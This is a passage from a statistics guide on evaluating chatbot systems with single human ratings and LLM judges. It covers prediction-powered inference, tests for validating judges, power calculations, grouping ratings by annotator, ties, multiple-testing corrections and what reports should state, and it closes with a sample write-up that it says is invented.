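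This estimate is less precise than the human ratings alone. If people and the judge agree on 72% of pairs, the estimate's margin of error is 7.6 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human ratings. The company has measured the judge's bias on only 200 pairs, and each disagreement makes that measurement noisier.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ. The estimate becomes

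human average + λ × (judge's average on unrated pairs − judge's average on rated pairs)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/M) × Var(f))

which the company can estimate from the 200 pairs that have both ratings. Here λ is about 0.39. The estimate is 56.4%, with a margin of 6.3 points, about what 240 human ratings would have given. The judge has saved the company about 40 human ratings, or $80, before counting the cost of 1,800 more prompts.

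A better judge would save more human ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human ratings needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. A judge that explains half the variation would therefore cut the number by about half. In the example, the correlation between the judge's choices and people's is 0.43, so R² is only 0.18.

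Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six collections of translations that people had already scored. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores, estimated the difference between two systems from the rest, and compared the estimate with the difference in the full data. The 95% confidence intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

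Their results also support having both systems answer the same prompts. Using different prompts for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate on all six collections, with average increases of 11% to 167%.

The method needs enough human ratings to measure the judge's error. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* finds that its formulas become noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 human ratings. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the usual significance test could produce too many false positives when there were few human ratings, and they suggest a permutation test instead. Rare behaviours are again a problem, because if 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains only about four harmful ones.

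### What single human ratings do to the correction

Noise in the human ratings limits how many of them even a perfect judge can replace. If people err on 17% of pairs, a judge that always picks the better response has a correlation of only about 0.66 with their choices. R² is then 0.44, so the judge can replace at most about 44% of the human ratings. When the two systems are close, this limit is roughly 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two people agree. The limit assumes that the judge doesn't share people's mistakes.

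Bias does more harm, because the method moves the judge's average towards the human average even when the human average is wrong. If the only annotator were the one who dislikes long answers and prefers B on 41% of pairs, the simple correction would change the judge's 63% to 42%, however many pairs the judge rated.

The same limit appears in the earlier example with five-point scores. A perfect judge and unlimited extra prompts would lower the standard error from 0.110 to 0.095 with ten annotators, but only from 0.220 to 0.212 with one, because the judge can't average out a single annotator's leaning.

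Research on the method often doesn't address this problem. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) illustrates its estimator with an example that treats an expert's rating as the true quality of a response. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model disagreement between annotators as a separate source of variance. Their confidence intervals, like the usual ones, are therefore too narrow for claims about people other than the annotators.

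### Why one person's labels can't validate a judge

If the company wants the judge to replace the specialist, how often the two agree is a flawed test, because even a judge that never makes a mistake would agree only 83% of the time with a specialist who errs on 17% of pairs.

If e is the specialist's error rate and j is the judge's, their agreement rate is

a = (1 − e) × (1 − j) + e × j

The company can measure a, but that leaves two unknowns. If they agree on 75% of pairs, all of these are possible:

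| Specialist's error rate | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 17% | 12% |
| 25% | 0% |

The specialist is better than the judge in the first two rows and worse in the last two. Having the same person rate more pairs would make the 75% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which row is right.

Agreement above the ceiling means that the judge shares some of the specialist's errors. If the specialist errs on 17% of pairs and the judge still agrees with the specialist on 90%, both must be wrong on at least 7%. The judge may have learned the specialist's habits from examples in its prompt, or the two may share a bias.

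The ceiling also differs between tasks, so the same score can be good on one and poor on another. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated it from how closely a single person's ratings matched the group's. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.59 on news summaries, where the estimated ceiling was 0.62, and 0.63 on English–German translations, where it was 0.81. GPT-4o was therefore about as good as one human rater on the summaries but much worse than one on the translations. On recipes, its correlation was 0.78, above the estimated ceiling of 0.65, which is possible because a judge can match a group's average better than most of the group's members do. Similarly, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the GDPval experts 66% of the time, which is a better result than it seems alone because the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

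A second person's ratings supply the missing information, at least in this simple model. If two people agree with each other on 72% of pairs and each agrees with the judge on 75%, then

(1 − 2j)² = (2 × 0.75 − 1)² / (2 × 0.72 − 1) = 0.57

so j is about 0.12, and the judge is better than either person. Like the earlier formula for two annotators, this one misses any mistakes that they all share.

### Testing a judge against several people

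*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* compares the judge with human annotators without estimating anyone's error rate. The test requires at least three people to rate the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person is closer to the others' ratings. Ties count for both. The judge beats an annotator if a significance test supports the claim that it is closer about as often as the annotator is, after an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

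The test requires three people because it compares both the judge and a left-out annotator with the remaining annotators. With two people, only one annotator would remain, and the comparison would depend on that person's quirks.

The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, especially if they are experts. Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so the paper recommends that researchers report how well their annotators agree.

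On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one way of prompting. None passed on the tenth, where people chose the better of two chatbot conversations. That dataset is the closest of the ten to the company's task. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and today's models might pass.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that doesn't need the same people to rate every item, so it suits a pool of annotators. The test takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes, repeating this many times on resampled items. The judge passes if the results show that disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.40 among people, disagreement is 0.60, and alpha with the judge included must be reliably above 0.34.

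Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Picking the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47%, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

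One image dataset had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked against them. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

Passing the test means little if the human annotators barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found that a judge answering at random could pass when alpha among the annotators was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that no test based on human ratings can detect a bias that the humans and the judge share.

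Both tests are expensive for a small study. Three ratings of each of 100 pairs would cost the company $600, compared with $400 for its original 200 ratings. Testing makes sense if the company plans to use the judge on many later versions of B, but not for a single comparison. A company whose only authority is its specialist can use a variant of the older test. Several non-experts rate the same items, and the judge must agree with the specialist about as well as the non-experts do. The company still has to pay the non-experts, and the ratings used as the standard still include the specialist's mistakes.

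### Consistent judges and accurate judges

Language models often give inconsistent verdicts when they judge the same text more than once. Checking for this costs little, since a team only has to run the judge several times, but consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the models checked whether summaries matched their source articles, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On chatbot conversations, the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of conversations.

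Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by one to three percentage points. Turning off the randomness in the models' output makes a judge repeatable, but Haldar and Hockenmaier report that it lowered accuracy. The drops were less than a point, about as large as the usual variation between runs, so it is safer to say that turning off the randomness didn't help accuracy.

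A language model can score answers consistently and still score them badly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100, and two small open models scored every answer three times. Llama 3 gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen 2.5 did so on 92.3%. But the correlation between their average scores and the people's was only 0.275 for Llama 3 and 0.340 for Qwen 2.5. Llama 3 was more consistent but less accurate, and overrated the answers by 23 points on average.

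Noise in the human scores can't explain this, because two annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967. That is surprisingly high for a task that included writing and reasoning. Perhaps many answers were so bad that any annotator would have scored them low. Length doesn't explain it either, since adjusting for it barely changed the correlations between the judges' scores and the human scores.

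The two models' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, higher than either model's correlation with people's scores. As at TREC, the models agreed with one another partly because of factors that didn't affect people's scores. Larger models would probably have done better on these answers, but repeated runs couldn't have shown that.

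## Analysing and reporting a small study

Careful blinding and a clear rubric don't help much if a study is too small to answer its question. Before rating begins, the company should work out how small a difference its study could detect.

### How many judgments a comparison needs

Let d be the true win rate minus one half, so d is 0.06 when B really wins 56% of comparisons. With n independent judgments, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, and it differs significantly from 50% at the 5% level if it lands at least 1.96 standard errors away. For a 90% chance of this (90% power), the true win rate has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond that line, because a normally distributed result falls more than 1.28 standard errors short of its average only 10% of the time. So d must equal (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n, which rearranges to

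n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4 × d²) ≈ 2.63 / d²

| True win rate | Judgments needed for 90% power |
|---|---|
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 58% | 411 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 65% | 117 |
| 70% | 66 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of judgments needed. Readers can check the formula against *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, which calculated that it needed about 114 observations to detect a win rate of 65%.

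The company's first study, with 200 judgments, had 90% power only if B's true win rate was about 61.5% or more. If the true win rate was 56%, it had about a 40% chance of a significant result. With 170 judgments, a study has 90% power only if the true win rate is about 62% or more.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. In six of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, the leading model's win rate was no more than 10 points above 50%. The median margin above 50% in those six pairs was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, three of 15 pairs were that close, and their median margin of 3.7 points would take about 1,900 votes to detect. The typical Arena pair had a margin of 32 points, which 26 votes could detect.

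The share of close comparisons is uncertain because the groups contain only six and three pairs, and heavily voted pairs are not a random sample. But a company comparing two versions of its own system will probably see a small lead more often than a public site that compares models from different makers.

The paper also suggests that a team with too small a budget could switch to curated prompts, because these produce larger leads. Its evidence for this is mixed. The leads on MT-Bench were slightly smaller than those in Arena at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles. The paper also reports that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena as in MT-Bench. But the Arena figure includes differences between voters, which can't be separated from differences between prompts because nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair of models.

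The formula assumes independent judgments, which real annotators rarely provide, so its results are minimums. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) handles this well by reporting its sample-size calculations, stating that they assumed independent observations, and describing them as approximate planning benchmarks.

### Why pilot estimates mislead

The company needs a value for d to use the formula. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In its example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56%, so the full study needs 731 judgments.

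A pilot of 50 judgments is too small to show how many the full study needs. If B wins 28 of the 50, the 95% interval for its win rate is 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, the full study needs 66 judgments, and if it is 50%, B has no lead to detect.

Suppose B's true win rate is 56%. About one pilot in four will show 62% or more by luck, and the formula will then give a sample size of at most 183 judgments. A study with 183 judgments has only a 37% chance of detecting B's real lead, although the team believes it has planned for 90%.

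In the paper, leads after 50 votes put model pairs in nearly the same order as their final leads did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This is weak support for small pilots, because many of the leads were large and easy to tell apart, and the final figures presumably include the first 50 votes.

Selection adds to the problem because teams tend to continue with the ideas whose pilots looked good, and those pilots overestimate the improvement on average. Selecting significant results causes the same bias. If B's true win rate is 56%, the studies of 200 judgments that reach significance will show an average win rate of about 59%, which exaggerates B's lead by more than half.

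It is safer to base d on the decision the study will inform. If a new system costs more to run and the company would switch only for a win rate of at least 55%, the study needs about 1,050 judgments, whatever the pilot showed. The pilot is still useful for testing the rubric and timing the work, and it may show that one system is so much better that a large study is unnecessary.

### When a study finds no difference

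Suppose B wins 104 of 200 comparisons, or 52%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 59%. The difference is not significant, and the study has shown only that B is unlikely to be much worse than A or overwhelmingly better. It has not shown that the two systems perform equally well, because the interval includes a 59% win rate for B, which could matter a great deal to the company.

To claim that two systems are about equal, the company has to decide in advance what counts as equal. If it chooses a win rate between 45% and 55%, the usual test requires the whole 90% interval to fall inside that range. Even if the systems are exactly equal, the company needs about 1,080 judgments for a 90% chance of showing it. A team that can't collect that many should report its interval and say the study was too small to settle the question.

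### A sole annotator's 58%

The company has now built a third system, C. The product specialist alone judges C against B on 200 new prompts, and C wins 116 times, or 58%. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 51% to 65% and a p-value of about 0.02. Many reports would end the analysis there and state that people prefer C.

That interval covers only the specialist's own preferences. For a claim about annotators in general, whose own win rates have a standard deviation of s, the standard error becomes

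√(0.035² + s²)

If s is 5 points, the standard error is 6.1 points and the interval widens to about 46% to 70%, which includes 50%.

The specialist's ratings contain no information about s, but the company can do a sensitivity analysis to find how large s would have to be to change the conclusion. The lower end of the interval reaches 50% when the standard error is 8/1.96, or 4.1 points. This happens when s is √(4.1² − 3.5²), or just over 2 points.

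| Standard deviation of annotators' win rates | 95% interval for annotators in general |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 51% to 65% |
| 2 points | 50% to 66% |
| 3 points | 49% to 67% |
| 5 points | 46% to 70% |
| 10 points | 37% to 79% |

A two-point disagreement is small. In Jha's comparison of experts with crowdworkers, even the averages of whole pools differed by about that much, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across the six models.

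Individuals differed far more in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories and chose the better one in each. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The share of pairs in which a student chose the reasoning model's story ranged from 36.7% to 80%. That is a gap of 43 points, whereas chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17 points between the highest and lowest of seven people judging 60 pairs each.

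If the researchers had hired only one of these two students, the usual 95% interval would have excluded 50%, and the study would have found that readers prefer either reasoning models or the alternatives, depending on which student it was. The paper's statistical model implies that s was roughly 11 to 18 points, depending on which models wrote the stories. Taste matters more in fiction than in customer service, so the company's s is probably smaller, but it would have to be very small for the 58% result to remain significant.

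The same calculation shows that extra ratings from one person add little information. If s is 5 points, two judgments by the same annotator have a correlation of about 0.05²/0.25, or 0.01. By the formula used earlier for several ratings of the same pair, the specialist's 200 judgments carry as much information as 200/(1 + 199 × 0.01), or about 67, independent ones. No number of judgments by the specialist can carry more information than 100 independent ones. A study with 100 independent judgments reliably detects only win rates of about 66% or more.

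*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a formula for this kind of correlation but reports that such correlation had a negligible effect on the Arena votes. The check covered only correlation between votes on the same prompt, and almost every vote had its own prompt. The finding doesn't apply to a study where one person casts all the votes.

Having a second person rate a small subset would not give a usable value of s either. If a colleague judges 40 of the specialist's pairs and the two agree on 72%, the difference between their win rates has a margin of error of about 16 points. The company should therefore show the interval for several values of s, along with the tipping point of about 2 points, and take any better value from a larger study with similar annotators. If its budget allows, it can instead have several people judge new pairs.

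### Grouping ratings by annotator and prompt

When several people share the work, their ratings do contain some information about how much they differ, and the analysis should use it. Suppose ten annotators had each judged 20 of the 200 pairs, and C had again won 116. The annotators individually preferred C in 8, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, 13, 14 and 15 of their pairs. The simplest correct analysis treats each annotator as one observation:

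1. Calculate each annotator's win rate. These run from 40% to 75%.
2. Take their standard deviation, which is 11.1 points.
3. Divide it by the square root of the number of annotators, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points.
4. Multiply by 2.26 instead of 1.96, because ten annotators give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The interval is 50.1% to 65.9%. The standard error is nearly the same as before because these annotators differed about as much as expected by chance over 20 pairs each. If they had differed more, the standard error would have been larger. The multiplier comes from the t distribution and depends on the number of annotators, not the number of ratings. It is 2.78 with five annotators, 4.30 with three, 12.7 with two and undefined with one.

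When annotators have unequal workloads, a cluster-robust standard error serves the same purpose. It adds up each annotator's deviations from the overall average before squaring the total, so a consistent leaning counts in full instead of being treated as many small independent errors. It also needs a correction when there are few annotators.

A bootstrap should likewise resample whole annotators, keeping all of each person's ratings together. For the ten annotators above, this gives an interval of about 51.5% to 64.5%, which is slightly too narrow because the bootstrap lacks the correction for small numbers. With only one annotator, it draws the same person every time and gives an interval of 58% to 58%, because variation between annotators can't be estimated from one person's ratings.

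The conclusion from a bootstrap can depend on which unit is resampled. In the story study, GPT-5 received 60.0% of the votes against the older GPT-4o when GPT-5 set its own reasoning length. If the 140 votes were independent, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 68%. When the researchers resampled the story pairs but kept the same seven readers, GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.9% of 10,000 resamples. They also fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates an overall preference along with a random shift for each pair and each reader. Its interval was 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50%.

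*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* rightly uses the wider interval but interprets it a little too confidently. It concludes that differences due to reasoning are small compared with those due to readers' individual tastes. But the interval reaches 77.5%, so the average preference for GPT-5 could still be large, and seven readers are too few to settle the question.

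Other studies resample individual votes. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, calculated intervals for its ranking this way, using 2,696 votes from seven annotators. Those intervals mostly show how the ranking might change if the same seven people voted again, so they are probably too narrow for a claim about viewers in general.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) is more cautious. Its 34 participants each made several choices between a personalised response and another, and chose the personalised one 62% of the time. The study used the number of participants, not the number of choices, as its sample size. That sample was too small to detect a preference below about 74%, so the paper presented the 62% as descriptive evidence only. Treating each participant as a single yes-or-no observation is stricter than necessary, because a person's average over several choices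 is less noisy than one choice, but it is a much smaller mistake than treating every choice as independent.

Related prompts need grouping too. Five questions from the same customer conversation may all favour the system that understood the conversation. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), standard errors that allowed for groups of related questions were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those that didn't. For such groups, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends cluster-robust standard errors with a small-sample correction, citing simulations in which they were more accurate than a bootstrap. If the company drew its 200 prompts separately and each has one rating, grouping by prompt changes nothing.

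The choice of confidence interval can also matter in a small study. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. For 116 wins out of 200, the Wilson interval, a common alternative, is 51.1% to 64.6%, which is close to the usual interval. The difference matters a lot for rare events. If an annotator finds two harmful responses among 100, the usual formula gives −0.7% to 4.7%, while the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0%.

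### Ties

If annotators can call a tie, the same ratings can produce several win rates. Suppose C wins 90 comparisons, loses 60 and ties 50:

- Leaving out the ties, C wins 90 of 150, or 60%.
- Counting each tie as half a win, C scores 115 of 200, or 57.5%.
- As a share of all comparisons, C wins 45%.

The last figure makes C look worse than B, although C won more often than it lost. Cohere counts ties as half a win in *Command A*. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) excludes them but reports the tie rate separately. Either method is acceptable if the report gives the number of wins, ties and losses, because a reader can then calculate the other figures.

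Ties are more common when systems are close. Among the well-sampled Arena pairs, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs with a lead of 10 points or less. At the higher rate, a team that needs 731 decisive judgments has to collect about 930 in total.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also reports that counting ties as half a win makes a lead harder to detect, and that its closest pairs then need about 60% more judgments. This result appears to come from applying a formula for wins and losses to data that also contain halves. Counting ties as half shrinks both the lead and the spread of the ratings. In the example above, C's lead is 2.45 standard errors from zero under either method, so the company should choose the figure that is easiest to explain.

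Annotators also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. A sole annotator who avoids ties will therefore report fewer of them than one who uses them freely, even if both have the same preferences.

The company should settle its rule before it sees the results, particularly if it has to combine two ratings of some pairs. Jha tried five rules for combining ratings. The share of comparisons on which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule. Four of the rules left the ranking of six models unchanged, and the fifth changed the positions of four models.

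### Testing several things at once

At a 5% significance level, about one test in 20 gives a false positive when there is no real difference, so a study that runs many tests will probably get at least one. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared every pair, using six tests. At least one test was significant in 19% of the simulations.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six tests, each needs a p-value below 0.0083. In the simulations, this lowered the rate of false alarms to 4.2%. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and three did afterwards.

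Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and finds every significant result that Bonferroni does, and sometimes more. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the company asks about accuracy, tone and overall preference and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three pass, whereas only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

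These corrections require more data. With six tests, the Bonferroni threshold raises the number of judgments needed for 90% power by about 46%. A small study should therefore name one main question in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. C's 58% in the specialist's ratings had a p-value of about 0.02. If overall preference was one of three questions and the other two had larger p-values, even the narrow claim about the specialist's preferences would not be significant after correction. Win rates for separate topics, such as refunds or deliveries, also count as tests if the company searches for one that stands out.

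### What published studies report

Most published evaluations leave out much of this information. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers in full. The papers came from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, and all of them used people to evaluate long-form text written by a model.

Among the surveyed papers that gave the figures, the median study had three annotators and 170 samples. Nearly a quarter of papers did not report the number of annotators. Of the papers with more than one annotator, 51% reported agreement between them. About one paper in ten gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human ratings, and no paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size. The typical paper reported seven of the 20 details covered by the survey.

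Only 22% of the papers used paired comparisons, so the median of 170 can't be converted directly into a detectable win rate. But a typical-sized study that compared two systems, with one rating per pair, could reliably detect only a win rate of about 62% or higher. Even that assumes its annotators had no leanings, which is generous with three annotators.

The survey is a good test case because it is itself an annotation study in which most items had one rating. Two lead authors and three students read the papers. Their three weeks of training included independently labelling ten papers, discussing them, and then labelling five more. Each person then labelled a separate batch alone, and individual totals ranged from 50 to 138 papers. One of the lead authors later checked 105 papers labelled by others.

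Labelling each paper once was a reasonable choice, because the survey estimates averages over many papers and doesn't judge individual ones. The check on agreement is much weaker. It used only the five papers from the end of training, and it compared each student with the lead authors' agreed answers, so it doesn't show how often the two lead authors agreed independently. On yes-or-no questions, agreement was 81% and Cohen's kappa was 0.51. Each student answered 115 such questions, but an unusually clear or confusing paper would affect 23 of those answers at once. For any particular question, such as whether a paper reports agreement, each student gave only five answers.

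The reported figures are also inconsistent. The paper's methods section gives 81% and a kappa of 0.51 for yes-or-no questions, and kappas of about 0.5 for multiple-choice ones. A later paragraph, which Mei and colleagues offer as a template for reporting such studies, gives 73% and a kappa of 0.54 for yes-or-no questions, and kappas of 0.25 to 0.3 for multiple-choice ones.

The 105 rechecked papers could have resolved this, but the survey doesn't report how many labels the check changed. If the lead author had labelled those papers without seeing the first labels and recorded both sets, the same hours would have produced a doubly rated subset 21 times as large as the one used. The labels in that subset would also have come from ordinary annotation instead of training.

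Annotator errors probably don't undermine the finding of "about half". If annotators gave the wrong answer on 10% of papers in either direction, a true rate of 51% would be measured as 50.8%. Errors distort rates near zero more, as in the safety officer's study. The survey found that 11% of papers mentioned an ethics review, but if annotators were wrong in either direction just 5% of the time, the true figure would be about 7%. In practice, they were probably more likely to overlook a detail in an appendix than to imagine one, which would make reporting look worse than it is.

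The finding on power analysis is the most secure. Annotators found no power analysis in any of the 284 papers, and a language model that separately labelled 125 of them agreed every time. The rate in the wider literature is probably no more than about 1%, unless the annotators and the model miss the same cases.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, instead had more people label fewer papers. At least two people independently labelled each paper in their reference set and then resolved their disagreements. The set contains only 41 papers and cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 per paper. The independent labels agreed 79% of the time. The researchers tested language models against the reference set and used the best one to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from another 1,603 papers. The reference set makes it easier to judge how far to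 trust the survey's labels, although most of them come from a model.

Both surveys found large gaps in reporting. In the larger one, only 19% of annotation tasks came with a description of how annotators were trained. Studies that evaluated models often based their main claims on human ratings, yet they reported less than studies that built datasets. A conference checklist introduced in 2022 had no clear immediate effect on reporting.

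Authors can complete a reporting form without supplying the information it requires. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark of Quebec French grammar, includes a completed evaluation data sheet that lists the sample's statistical power as "a statistical power of X", with no number in place of the X.

### What a report must state

For a study with one rating per response, a reader needs at least the following:

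- where the prompts came from, how the team selected them, how many there were, and how many responses each system gave to each prompt
- how many annotators took part, who they were, how the team recruited, trained and paid them, and whether any of them had worked on the systems
- how many people rated each response, how the team divided the work, and the smallest and largest number of ratings per annotator
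- the exact question and rubric, whether annotators could call a tie, and what the team did to hide the systems' names and vary their order
- how the team chose the sample size, and the smallest difference that the study could reliably detect
- the counts of wins, losses and ties, with an interval and the unit that the analysis treated as independent
- how many comparisons the team tested, which one it had chosen as the main one, and any ratings that it removed
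- how many items had a second rating, how the team selected them, whether the second annotator saw the first rating, and the agreement
- whether the claim covers only these annotators or a wider group

A report should give the number of annotators separately from the number of ratings per response, because "one annotator per response" could mean that one person rated every response or that several people divided the responses among themselves.

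The team should also release the individual ratings with an anonymous code for each annotator, so that readers can redo the analysis with ratings grouped by annotator instead of having to treat every rating as independent. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, a public collection of ratings, because it contains only combined scores with no record of who gave them.

The product specialist's comparison of B and C might be reported like this. The details are invented, like the results:

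> The company drew 200 prompts at random from one month of customer questions and collected one response from B and one from C to each. One product specialist, who had not worked on either system, judged all 200 pairs. The form hid the systems' names, placed the responses in random order and did not allow ties. The specialist preferred C in 116 pairs (58%; 95% interval 51% to 65%). This interval applies only to the specialist's own preferences on similar prompts. The study cannot estimate how much annotators differ. If C's win rate varied between annotators with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval for annotators in general would be about 46% to 70%. A standard deviation of just over 2 points would be enough for the interval to include 50%. A colleague who had not helped write the rubric independently judged 40 randomly chosen pairs and made the same choice as the specialist in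 29 (72.5%; 95% interval 59% to 86%). The budget determined the sample size, which gave a 90% chance of detecting a win rate of about 61.5% or more in the specialist's preferences. Overall preference was the only question tested. The results show that this specialist tends to prefer C on questions of this kind, but do not establish that other qualified annotators or customers would.
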